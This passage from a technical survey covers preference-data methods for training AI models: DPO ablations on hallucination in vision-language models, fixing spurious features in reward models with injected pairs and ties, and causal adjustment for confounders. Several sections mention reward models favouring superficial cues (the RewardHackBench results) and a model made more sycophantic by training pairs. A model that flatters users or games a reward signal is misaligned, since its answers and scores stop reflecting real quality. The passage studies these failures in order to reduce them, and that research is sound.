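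In-context rewriting, which replaces simply pasting in the alternatives, is the step most concerned with style. It lowered the rate of absent objects from 8.0% to 5.9% but hardly changed accuracy on AMBER. Even this comparison doesn't isolate a difference in style between the two responses, because pasting can make both awkward and rewriting makes both more like the model's usual text.

### More learning from each pair

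Yu and colleagues tested deconfounding more directly by changing where the responses came from. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on three sets of pairs based on the prompts in the RLHF-V dataset. In the table, "own" means LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the response.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human correction | The original, from another model | 28.5 | 76.4 |
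| Human correction | Own | 25.7 | 73.3 |
| Own | Own | 10.1 | 80.1 |

The human corrections were more accurate than the model's own preferred responses, but the model learned less from them. Yu and colleagues suggest that the corrections introduced shallow patterns, such as habits of wording, that distinguished the preferred responses from the rejected ones.

The first row is hard to reconcile with this explanation. A correction shares nearly all its words with the original, so shallow patterns should have little influence. Yet after training on these pairs, the model mentioned absent objects slightly more often than after training on pairs where the rejected response was its own and the wording differed throughout. The closely matched pairs did better on AMBER, so style may matter there. On absent objects, the larger difference is between pairs whose preferred response contains outside text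 and pairs the model wrote entirely itself.

He and colleagues found that the source of the pairs had an even larger effect. They made one set of pairs with LLaVA-1.5-7B and another with OmniLMM-12B, using the same labeler, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on each. LLaVA mentioned absent objects in 5.9% of its descriptions after training on its own pairs and in 35.5% after training on OmniLMM's, although OmniLMM is the more accurate model.

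He and colleagues attribute this to inconsistency between the two models. But the comparison doesn't test whether deconfounding pairs by matching their responses helps, because in both datasets a single model wrote both responses in a pair and the same procedure matched them. The source of the data also mattered much less on AMBER, where accuracy was 82.1% with LLaVA's data and 80.1% with OmniLMM's.

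The number of pairs had a large effect too. With 2,000 pairs, topic-level rewriting reduced the rate of absent objects only to 41.67%, but with 8,000 it reached 8.52%. RLHF-V reached 12.2% with about 1,400 human corrections, though on a different and larger model. The larger set of pairs also means more training steps. If the model sees each pair once, at the batch size of eight that He and colleagues report, it trains for 1,000 steps instead of 250. Repeating the 2,000 pairs four times would show how much of the improvement needs new data.

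A model can also be cheap to train even if it learns little from each pair. He et al. estimate that topic-level rewriting reaches about the same hallucination rate as corrections by GPT-4V for roughly $10 instead of over $30.

### Likelihood and the model's own mistakes

If style isn't the main reason a model learns more from its own responses, two explanations remain. Text from elsewhere may be too unlikely under the reference model, or it may contain mistakes that the model doesn't make itself.

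Yang, Luo and colleagues favour the first explanation. They group methods by whether the reference model would be likely to write the responses. They note that RLAIF-V, which uses only responses the model wrote itself, outperforms methods that inject errors into correct responses or have an expert correct false ones. But these published methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of likelihood.

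The imitation experiment is more informative. Imitating GPT-4V's corrections before DPO made the preferred responses more likely but didn't change the contrast between GPT-4V's wording and LLaVA's. If that contrast were the main obstacle, imitation should have helped much less than it did. But imitation also helped without DPO, so the higher likelihood may not explain the whole improvement.

*P$^2$-DPO* goes further and describes it as mathematically impossible to learn responses that the reference model would never generate. This holds only for a probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every token at least some probability. Suppose a response has a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the reference model and training raises it to one half. In the penalised problem that DPO solves, with $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is

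$$0.1\left(0.5\log\frac{0.5}{10^{-20}}+0.5\log 0.5\right)\approx 2.2$$

points of reward. That is a high price, but a finite one. A small correction costs much less. If the model gives 11:20 a probability of 2% and 3:55 a probability of 40%, changing the time makes that part of the response only 20 times less likely.

This may be why corrections by an outside model can work well. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4V make minimal edits to LLaVA-1.5's descriptions. Plain DPO on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs lowered the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 47.3% to 6.1% and raised accuracy on HallusionBench from 41.8% to 43.7%. The preferred responses contained GPT-4V's words, but LLaVA wrote most of each response and made the mistakes that GPT-4V corrected.

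The second explanation is that the rejected responses need to contain the model's own mistakes. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports that a model's most common kinds of hallucination stay common after training on data it didn't generate. Training on the model's own responses directly lowers the probability of these hallucinations.

Yu and colleagues use this explanation for the poor results with RLHF-V's data, since the models that wrote most of those responses have different weaknesses from LLaVA-1.5-7B. It fits the OmniLMM experiment less well, because OmniLMM and LLaVA-1.5-7B seem to have similar weaknesses. Their scores across the same eight types of question have a correlation of 0.81. But OmniLMM mentioned absent objects in only 12.2% of its descriptions, compared with 53.6% for LLaVA, so its pairs may have contained too few of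 these mistakes.

Data from another model can still be useful. Yu and colleagues trained four other models on the pairs from OmniLMM's first round of RLAIF-V, and all of them hallucinated less. Some improved more than OmniLMM did.

A better test would start with pairs the model wrote itself and have another model paraphrase them without changing any facts. Paraphrasing both responses would make the original model less likely to produce them, but would keep the mistakes and the match in style. Paraphrasing only the preferred response would add a contrast in style. If the model learned less only in the second case, the contrast in style would be the cause.

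### Fewer errors or fewer statements

A model can hallucinate in fewer of its descriptions by mentioning fewer objects. If each description mentions 12 objects, and each object has an independent 5% chance of being absent from the image, 46% of descriptions will mention at least one absent object. With nine objects, 37% will, although each mention is as likely to be wrong as before.

Topic-level rewriting may encourage this. The table gives word counts for four example pairs from He and colleagues, with the rejected responses from both the greedy strategy and the curriculum.

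| Image | Preferred | Rejected, greedy | Rejected, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 61 | 96 | 84 |
| Skier | 49 | 75 | 52 |
| Table with pizzas | 84 | 107 | 96 |
| Busy street | 81 | 91 | 92 |

The preferred response is the shortest in all four chosen examples, though four examples can't show how common this is in the whole dataset. The preferred responses leave out two people and a bowl in the pizza picture, and the umbrellas in the street. If the highest-scoring statement about the umbrellas is that there are none, the natural rewrite drops them. Leaving out an absent object is correct, but it also correlates brevity with the preferred label. The greedy pairs here differ in length by an average of 23.5 words, compared with less than one word in RLAIF-V.

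Other results from He and colleagues count against a general loss of detail. GPT-4V compared preferred responses to 400 prompts and rated the rewritten ones more informative and more accurate than those chosen by ranking. The trained model's score on LLaVA-Bench, which covers conversation, detailed description and reasoning, rose from 59.7 to 69.2.

Coverage, the share of objects in the image that a description mentions, gives a more direct answer. *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures it for several released versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B and for its own version, which learns from new pairs throughout training. It also reports an F1 score for objects, which is high only if a model mentions most of the objects that are in the image and few that aren't.

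| Model | Descriptions with an absent object (%) | Object F1 | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 51.4 | 72.4 | 50.0 |
| HALVA (injected errors) | 43.4 | 76.0 | 52.9 |
| RLAIF-V | 9.4 | 69.8 | 49.8 |
| Yang, Luo and colleagues | 6.4 | 63.3 | 45.2 |
| OViP, two passes | 29.5 | 74.2 | 51.6 |

The two models with the fewest hallucinations also had the lowest F1 scores. RLAIF-V's score fell even though a much larger share of the objects it mentioned were in the images, so its coverage, the share of objects in the images that it mentioned, must have fallen. From the F1 scores and the error rates per mentioned object in RLAIF-V's paper, we estimate that coverage on Object HalBench fell from about 73% to 55%. On AMBER, however, it was almost unchanged. The loss seems to depend on the images and prompts, and it occurred on Object HalBench even though the average difference in length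 within the training pairs was less than one word.

In RLAIF-V's own tests, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 27.8% to 5.2%, so mentioning fewer objects doesn't explain all of the improvement. The model may have learned to leave out objects it was unsure about, which can be useful but is different from learning to recognize them more accurately. HALVA increased coverage while reducing hallucinations, although it reduced them much less.

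Liu and colleagues also found losses on general tests of visual understanding. Accuracy summed over four benchmarks fell by 6.7 points for RLAIF-V and by 11.8 for the model from Yang, Luo and colleagues, but rose by 0.9 for OViP after one pass.

### Checking and repairing released pairs

Developers can also try to improve pairs after someone else has released them. Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad (2026) did this in *Beyond Seeing* with 8,386 pairs from HSA-DPO, a method that detects false sentences in image descriptions and rewrites them. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini looked at each image and judged whether the preferred response was clearly better. A pair passed if either model approved it. When neither did, LLaVA-1.5-7B tried to repair the preferred response, and GPT-4.1 mini checked the repair.

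The judges accepted 7,818 pairs (93.2%) and rejected 568. LLaVA produced repairs for 473 of the rejected pairs, and 244 of those repairs passed. When the researchers added two worked examples to the judges' instructions, the number of rejected pairs more than doubled to 1,254, and 746 repairs passed. Because the pairs were the same both times, this kind of acceptance rate depends heavily on the instructions and is only a rough measure of label quality. No humans checked the judges' decisions.

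The researchers then trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the different sets. For the checked pairs, they used a version of DPO that requires a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses when the rejected one has more serious errors.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object (%) | AMBER, responses with a hallucination (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
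| None | 0 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 51.7 |
| As released, plain DPO | 8,386 | 37.7 | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| Checked and repaired | 8,062 | 36.0 | 25.5 | 49.6 |
| Checked and repaired, judges given examples | 7,874 | 40.3 | 26.9 | 50.4 |

Plain DPO on the released pairs did about as well as training on the checked ones. The rates on Object HalBench are consistent with a test of 300 descriptions. If so, the best checked set beat plain DPO by five descriptions. The set with the most repairs did worst. The loss changed along with the data, and each model was trained only once, so the study can't show whether checking or repair helped. There may have been too few faulty pairs to make much difference.

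Coverage fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points in these models. In the checked sets, this may be partly because the judges were instructed not to reject a preferred response only because it was shorter. In one of the worked examples, the approved response leaves out the false colour of an umbrella and an invented dog, and adds nothing in their place. But coverage fell just as much with the released pairs, so the tendency to say less was probably already in the data.

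### Evidence from newer models

None of these ablations used a model from 2025 or 2026. Even Alqahtani and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, which dates from 2023. However, He and colleagues repeated the comparison between ranking and rewriting on Qwen2-VL-2B, a model from 2024. Before training, 42.4% of its descriptions mentioned objects that weren't in the image, compared with 36.5% after training on ranked responses and 19.5% after training on topic-level rewrites. Rewriting did better even though the small model labelled its own alternatives, whereas a model with 34 billion parameters ranked the whole responses. Xu and colleagues found that their full method, which also selects images and weights errors by severity, reduced hallucinations in three other models from 2023 and early 2024.

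Newer models have less room for such large reductions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned absent objects in 13.7% of its descriptions in the MiniCPM-V 4.5 report, compared with over 50% for LLaVA-1.5-7B before training.

Blank and colleagues made OLMo 3, a 2025 model, more sycophantic with pairs of responses from two different writers, which supports the concern that such pairs are risky. Their experiments cover only text and don't test whether replacing segments would have prevented the effect.

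## Adding pairs that break a known correlation

Developers often can't afford to rebuild a preference dataset from matched responses, but they can keep the old pairs and add new ones in which the spurious feature doesn't go with the preferred label. For example, if preferred responses tend to be longer, the new pairs can include long responses that lose to short ones, or long and short responses that tie.

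### Putting the feature in the rejected response

Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o add jargon and four other features to rejected responses, but they had to choose the features themselves. *RewardExplainer*, published in September 2026, first searches for features that a reward model wrongly favours.

The search uses an explainer, a small language model that reads a prompt and two scored responses and suggests behaviours that may account for the higher score. The explainer first learns to imitate explanations by GPT-4o. To test the explainer's own suggestions, another language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if adding the behaviour raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score. Finally, DPO trains the explainer to prefer suggestions that passed over those that failed. For one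 reward model, FsfairX, this last step raised the explainer's pass rate from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o's suggestions.

One test used the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" to check whether the reward model favours responses that start with a direct answer. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the lower-scoring response raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. Moving the direct answer to the end of the other response lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8. This preference is sensible, so a preference can pass the test without being a bias.

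To find biases, the researchers took 50 pairs for each reward model and kept only the suggested biases that passed on pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered these, leaving six for the reward model RM-Mistral-7B: padding, polished vocabulary, repeating details from the user's message, drifting into related topics, assertive wording, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. To illustrate polished vocabulary, the researchers rewrote "You can expect around 70% accuracy" as "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%."

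For each bias, GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response in 500 Skywork pairs to include that bias, changing as little else as possible. A separate call to GPT-4o compared the two responses in random order. A pair stayed in the dataset only if the preferred response was better in substance and the bias appeared only in the rejected one. For RM-Mistral-7B, 775 of 3,000 pairs passed this check and a length filter. The researchers trained the reward model further on these pairs mixed with an equal number of ordinary pairs. For comparison, they also trained it on the same total number of pairs, all ordinary. In the table, RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench measure resistance to superficial cues, and JudgeBench measures general accuracy.

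| Reward model | Benchmark | Before | Ordinary pairs only | Half injected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| FsfairX | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | JudgeBench | 63.5 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
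| Skywork-Reward-V2 | RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | JudgeBench | 70.7 | 71.5 | 70.3 |

Ordinary pairs alone achieved 60–70% of the gain on RewardHackBench. The injected pairs mattered more on JudgeBiasBench. They were clearly better for the first two reward models but made almost no difference for the third, which was the most robust to begin with.

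The gains also don't match the biases very well. Most of the six biases concern style, but in RewardHackBench's style category, FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B scored slightly lower with injected pairs than with ordinary pairs alone. The injected pairs' largest advantage, about six points, was on sycophantic answers, partly because training on ordinary pairs had made both models worse there.

In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues made, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected responses, so its habits can become associated with the rejected label. The researchers had two language models rate the quality of some rewrites, and the average was above 9 out of 10. But GPT-5-mini had written those rewrites for testing explanations, so the ratings don't cover the pairs used for training. GPT-5-mini was also one of the two judges.

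### Borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to add pairs without naming any spurious feature. The method relies on the observation that a response's quality depends on the prompt, while its length, bold type and stock phrases do not. For example, a good description of a clock tower is a bad answer to a request for a soup recipe, but its length is the same whichever prompt it is paired with.

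For every pair in the dataset, their method borrows two other pairs at random. Suppose a prompt asks what time a clock shows, and the borrowed pairs contain two soup recipes and two cover letters. Together they yield 14 new pairs for the clock prompt:

- In eight pairs, one of the two answers about the clock meets a borrowed response and wins.
- In six pairs, two borrowed responses meet and tie, so the reward model should give each a 50% chance of being preferred.

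In the eight pairs with a winner, the winning and losing responses have about the same average length. If preferred responses are longer across the dataset, the preferred clock answer will tend to be longer than the borrowed rejected responses, while the rejected clock answer will tend to be shorter than the borrowed preferred ones. Both clock answers win all their pairs, so these differences roughly cancel. In the original data, the preferred response was longer in around 60% of pairs. After the additions, preferred and rejected responses were the longer ones nearly equally often.

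The rule also ranks a wrong answer, such as 3:55, above a soup recipe. Liu and colleagues assume that rejected responses are still acceptable because a model usually wrote them for that prompt. This seems harmless when the prompt is about a clock, but if the prompt asks for something dangerous, the rule ranks a compliant answer that labelers rejected above a harmless answer about something else.

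Many of the new pairs are too easy for a reward model to learn anything from. Liu and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The dataset grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million, which implies that the model was off by that much on about a third of the new pairs it checked.

The resulting robust reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, compared with 80.6% for the ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which could explain why reasoning didn't improve but not why it got worse. The robust model also trained on more than three times as many pairs, and they didn't compare it with a model trained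 on an equally large ordinary dataset.

They then used each reward model to label pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. The unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, while the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Most of the benefit therefore came from winning about as often with much shorter answers. The six ties per prompt contributed little. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.7%, and the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, was slightly higher.

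Liu and colleagues also planted an artifact in the training data by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the preferred responses. They then had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64 new responses, some of which began with the same words. The robust model chose those responses less often, although its training did not specifically target the phrase.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with deliberate edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then improves the weaker answer or worsens the better answer in one of these qualities, which gives pairs that are close to deconfounded. To create the ties, the method places edited and original pairs under unrelated questions.

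Adding a missing fact also makes an answer longer, and these ties address that side effect of the edits. Under an unrelated question, neither the fact nor the extra length makes the answer better, so the tie teaches the reward model to give no credit for length there. But a neural network could satisfy both kinds of pair by rewarding length only in answers that address the question.

The next table shows RewardBench accuracy for Bradley–Terry reward models, all trained from Gemma-2-9B. Here Srivastava and colleagues trained the robust reward model themselves on a different dataset.

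| Category | Ordinary | Robust reward model | Causal rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| Difficult chat | 58.9 | 69.2 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 69.3 | 73.1 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Average | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |

The largest gain is in safety. With reward models that read both responses together and pick one, the average lead over the robust reward model was larger, at 5.3 points. This lead fell to 2.6 points when the smaller Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini as the editor. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method does more than pass on the editor's knowledge, though the size of the fall suggests that this knowledge matters too.

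They also compared several ways to make ties, and each beat training on the edits alone. Ties under unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Ties in which the editor rewrote the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but kept its original style did best on reWordBench. That benchmark rewords test items or adds irrelevant text to them.

Simple paraphrases are riskier because they can accidentally change an answer's quality, and their changes may not resemble the differences between real responses. Reward models trained with these ties still lost accuracy on reworded text. The relative drop from RewardBench to reWordBench was about 20% with causal rubrics and 22% for the robust reward model.

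### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues use ties to train a language model directly with DPO. A tie here is a pair of equally good responses to the same prompt that differ in spurious features, such as a confident description and a hedged one that both give the time as 11:20. They choose the "preferred" response at random and add the pair to the dataset like any other, so the DPO loss function stays the same.

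Random labels push a biased model towards indifference. Suppose the model's reward for the confident description is one point higher. If the label also favours the confident description, the model is already mostly right, so the training step strengthens its preference with a weight of only $1-\sigma(1)=0.27$. If the label favours the hedged description, the step weakens the preference with a weight of $\sigma(1)=0.73$. Over many ties, the weakening steps outweigh the strengthening ones, and the preference shrinks until the model gives both responses the same reward and the two weights are equal.

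In a deconfounded pair, the two responses don't differ in the spurious feature, so a training step on the pair leaves the weight on that feature unchanged. If the model has already learned to score confident answers higher, for example, only a pair whose responses differ in confidence can directly correct this.

The equilibrium equations for accuracy and length show how large the effect can be. Take the earlier case in which $\mu_i=0.4$, $\mu_s=0.3$ and the cross term is 0.5. Let half of the data be ties with a mean squared length difference of 4. The ties add nothing to $\mu$, because the random labels average out, and nothing to the terms that involve accuracy, because accuracy doesn't differ. They only raise the coefficient of $\theta_s$ in the second equation from 1 to 5:

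$$\theta_i+0.5\,\theta_s=0.4,\qquad 0.5\,\theta_i+5\,\theta_s=0.3.$$

The weight on length falls from 0.133 to 0.021. The weight on accuracy rises from 0.333 to 0.389 because the weight on length no longer captures part of accuracy's effect. Moya and colleagues call this decontamination, and they confirmed it in simulations of the simplified model.

The table compares ties with other additions to the same data. It assumes that deconfounded and injected pairs have the same accuracy differences as the original pairs, and that the rejected response in each injected pair is one unit longer than the chosen one.

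| Added pairs | Share of all data | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.333 | 0.133 |
| Deconfounded | 50% | 0.371 | 0.114 |
| Ties | 50% | 0.389 | 0.021 |
| Ties | 90% | 0.399 | 0.003 |
| Length injected into the rejected response | 10.6% | 0.400 | 0 |
| Length injected into the rejected response | 50% | 0.419 | −0.371 |

Deconfounded pairs lower the weight on length slightly, but only because the weight on accuracy rises and accuracy explains more of the labels. If length didn't vary with accuracy in the original data, the weight on length would stay at 0.3 however many deconfounded pairs the developer added. If ties made up half of the data, it would drop to 0.06.

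Injected pairs are more efficient than ties at first. About a tenth of the data is enough to bring the weight on length to zero, but with more than that the weight becomes negative and the model penalizes length. Ties can't overshoot in this way, so a developer who uses them doesn't need to know how strong the bias is before correcting it.

The responses don't have to be exactly equal either. If the ties also have a mean squared accuracy difference of 0.1, again with random labels, the weights become 0.352 and 0.025. The weight on accuracy is lower than with exact ties, but still higher than without the ties.

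In the hotel experiment, irrelevant details such as the street number correlated almost perfectly with quality. Moya and colleagues added ties, or pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, until ties made up 30% of the training data. They gave one hotel in each pair, chosen at random, the most impressive irrelevant details and the other the least impressive. In a second set of ties, used for comparison, the irrelevant details still followed the small differences in quality, so they varied much less within a pair. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

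| Training data | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4 | 82.9 | 86.7 |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2 | 81.9 | 76.9 |

High-contrast ties made the model much more robust without reducing its accuracy under the original correlation. Since both sets had the same number of ties, the larger gain under the reversed correlation must come from the contrast rather than the extra data. Even when ties made up only 10% of the data, accuracy under the reversed correlation rose by 11.4 points, about half of the gain from a 50% share.

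The pattern across the three tests is hard to explain, though. A model that ignored the irrelevant details should do equally well on all of them, and one that still relied on the details should do worst when the correlation reverses. But with high-contrast ties, the model did worst when there was no correlation. Perhaps the tests differ in difficulty for other reasons.

### Choosing which ties to use

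In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya and colleagues ask which ties are worth training on. Let $m$ be the difference in reward that a model trained on ordinary pairs gives to the two responses, and $d$ their difference in spurious features. Averaged over both possible labels, the slope of the loss for a tie is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac m2\right)d.$$

If the model already scores both responses equally, $m$ is zero and the tie changes nothing. When the scores differ by one point, $\tfrac12\tanh(\tfrac12)$ is 0.23, which is the average of the two opposing forces in the example of the confident description.

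They derive two rules for ranking ties. The influence rule predicts how much each tie will reduce the model's overall reliance on spurious features. It accounts for how the weights on intended features readjust as the spurious ones change. Because of this readjustment, weakening the model's reliance on one combination of features can strengthen its reliance on another, so some ties increase overall reliance. In simulations with known features, the rule correctly predicted whether a tie would increase or reduce overall reliance for 99.8% of ties.

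The margin rule picks the ties with the largest $|m|$. It needs only the probabilities of the two responses under the trained model and the reference model, while the influence rule also needs slopes and an estimate of the loss function's curvature. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the original data, no other rule based on $m$ alone does better on average.

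They tested both rules on a new version of the hotel task and on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. In the second task, the safe answer was always preferred and usually had more emojis. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy of it without emojis. The table shows Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy when the correlation is reversed, after training with 500 ties.

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties chosen by the margin rule |
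|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6 | 92.1 |
| Emojis | 59.3 | 68.4 |

Adding 300 ties chosen by the margin rule on hotels, or 500 on emojis, worked better than adding 750 random ties. The influence rule did about as well on hotels and somewhat worse on emojis, so its extra computation didn't improve results. Either rule's advantage over random selection disappears as the selection grows to include all available ties.

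The margin rule could be less safe with real data. A large $m$ may mean that the model relies on a spurious feature, but it may also mean that one response really is better and someone wrongly labeled the pair a tie. The rule would then pick these false ties first. This was very unlikely in these experiments, because the researchers made every tie by editing only irrelevant details or emojis.

### Judging that two responses are equal

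Ties replace the problem of judging which response is better with the problem of judging whether two responses are equally good. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that true quality is hidden and that they have no general method for constructing ties. A labeler who overlooks errors in confident answers might rate a confident but wrong answer of 3:55 and a hedged but correct answer of 11:20 as equally good. Training on this tie would weaken any preference the model has for the correct time.

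A wrong preference label would do more damage than a false tie. If the labeler chose the confident answer of 3:55, every training step on the pair would push the model toward the wrong time. With a false tie, the pair stops changing the model once it is indifferent between the two answers.

Random labels on near-equal responses can't strengthen the bias that the developer wants to remove, because they don't depend on the responses. If labelers instead looked more closely and picked the slightly better response, their labels could strengthen that bias, because tone or length is most likely to sway them when the choice is close.

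A more basic objection is that adding ties assumes the problem away, since it only changes the dataset to weaken the spurious correlation. But ties are an especially easy way to make that change. To make injected pairs, a developer must name a feature and be able to add it to a response. Tied responses only need to be equally good and happen to differ in the feature, because labeling them at random weakens the correlation.

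This reply has a limit when people can judge only how good a response looks. If most labels come from a quick reading but experts can check a smaller number of responses thoroughly, adding pairs that the experts label as ties will reduce the model's reliance on whatever impresses a hurried reader. These pairs won't correct errors that the experts share with hurried readers.

Ties also don't correct for a feature if the tied responses never differ in it. When the spurious features are unknown, Moya and colleagues suggest varying several likely features at once, or borrowing responses from other prompts as Liu and colleagues do. In their language model experiments, Moya and colleagues knew the spurious features and varied them on purpose, so the experiments don't show how well ties work against unidentified features.

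The sycophancy that OLMo 3 acquired from delta learning would be a difficult test of this method. Ties between responses from the same two writers might vary whatever carries the hidden trait, but they would be hard to find because the two writers' responses are rarely equally good.

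## Correcting for confounders without new pairs

A developer who can't rebuild a preference dataset or add pairs to it can still change how a model learns from it. Most methods for this come from causal inference and suit confounding in the strict sense, where a common cause affects both the texts and the labels.

### When users write the prompts and choose the responses

In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point to a common cause in HH-RLHF, which is the task people had when they produced the data. In one task, people sought help from a model, with prompts such as "Write a poem about friendship", and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they probed for unsafe behaviour, with prompts such as "Explain how to hack a phone", and chose the safer response. The task therefore affected the prompt, the responses and the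 label.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Half of users want helpful answers and half want safe ones. Every pair contains one response that is more helpful and one that is safer, and users choose the one that fits their aim 90% of the time. Safety-minded users write risky prompts with probability $\rho$, and the others write ordinary prompts with the same probability. At $\rho=0.5$ the prompt is unrelated to the aim, and at $\rho=1$ only safety-minded users write risky prompts. The table shows what a reward model that doesn't know the users' aims would learn from 10,000 pairs.

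| $\rho$ | Predicted chance that the safer response wins on a risky prompt | Risky prompts from users who want help |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 500 |
| 0.99 | 89% | 50 |
| 1 | 90% | 0 |

The users' tastes are the same in every row. As $\rho$ rises, the model attributes more of the user's preference to the prompt. For example, a security consultant who asks how phone hacking works, and wants help, would choose the helpful response 90% of the time. At $\rho=0.9$, the model predicts 18%.

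If the developers recorded each user's aim, they can give it to the reward model as an input, and the model can learn a separate preference for each aim. But at $\rho=0.99$ only 50 pairs show what help-seekers want on risky prompts, and at $\rho=1$ there are none. In that case the data fit equally well whether users follow their aim on every prompt or everyone prefers safe answers on risky prompts, and more pairs from the same source wouldn't show which is true.

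### Assumptions behind a causal estimate

To estimate what causes a preference, researchers usually rely on three assumptions:

- **No interference.** A labeler's choice depends on the texts that this labeler sees, and not on the texts that other people see.
- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the texts that someone sees are unrelated to how that person would judge them.
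- **Overlap.** Every kind of person has some chance of seeing every kind of text that the estimate covers. At $\rho=1$ this fails.

Developers can satisfy the second assumption by assigning texts to labelers at random. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* that many crowdsourced datasets are already collected this way and can serve as randomised experiments.

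Random assignment applies to whole texts, so it doesn't separate features that occur together in them. If long responses contain more detail, they still do after random assignment, and researchers can't use the ratings to separate the effects of length and detail. These methods can correct for who judged which text, but they don't remove a taste that the labelers share. If labelers like a confident tone, for example, tone is a cause of their choices, and a correct causal estimate will include it.

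### Averaging over the confounder

When the developers know the confounder, they can use backdoor adjustment. The name refers to the indirect path from the responses back through the confounder to the label, which the adjustment blocks. Write $u$ for the confounder and $L$ for the label. Then

$$P(L\mid do(x,y_1,y_2))=\sum_u P(L\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)\,P(u).$$

The $do$ means that someone sets the prompt and responses instead of observing the ones people produced. The formula weights each group by its share of all users, $P(u)$, while an ordinary average uses its share of the users who wrote that kind of prompt. For risky prompts at $\rho=0.9$, the ordinary average is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=82\%$, and the adjusted average is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1=50\%$.

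The adjusted figure is the preference of a randomly chosen user, which may not be what the developer wants. For a request to hack a phone, a developer might reasonably rely on people who were thinking about safety, but adjustment gives half the weight to people who weren't.

The formula also needs $P(L\mid x,y_1,y_2,u)$ for every $u$, including the choices of help-seekers on risky prompts. In HH-RLHF the task largely determined the kind of prompt, so $\rho$ is close to 1. Le and colleagues also use SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies with labels based on users' votes. The confounder in SHP is which of 18 communities a post belongs to. A question posted to AskAcademia has no votes from AskAnthropology. In both datasets, a model has to estimate the missing preferences from other prompts.

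Le and colleagues build the adjustment into DPO. They insert a value of the confounder into the prompt, compute the DPO loss, repeat this for other values, and average. Their loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p(u)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log g_u(y_w)-\beta\log g_u(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $g_u(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of $y$ when the prompt includes $u$.

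This loss doesn't carry out the adjustment in the formula. It draws $u$ independently of the pair, so a pair from the harmlessness task also appears with the helpfulness tag and its label unchanged. In the example, the best prediction under either tag is then the observed 82%, and so is their average. With enough data and a flexible model, training with this loss reproduces the confounded preference. To get 50%, the developer would have to train on each pair with its own tag and average over the tags afterwards.

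The method beat plain DPO in most of the researchers' tests. In the table, accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher DPO reward. The win rate is how often a larger model judges the trained model's answer to be better than the dataset's preferred response.

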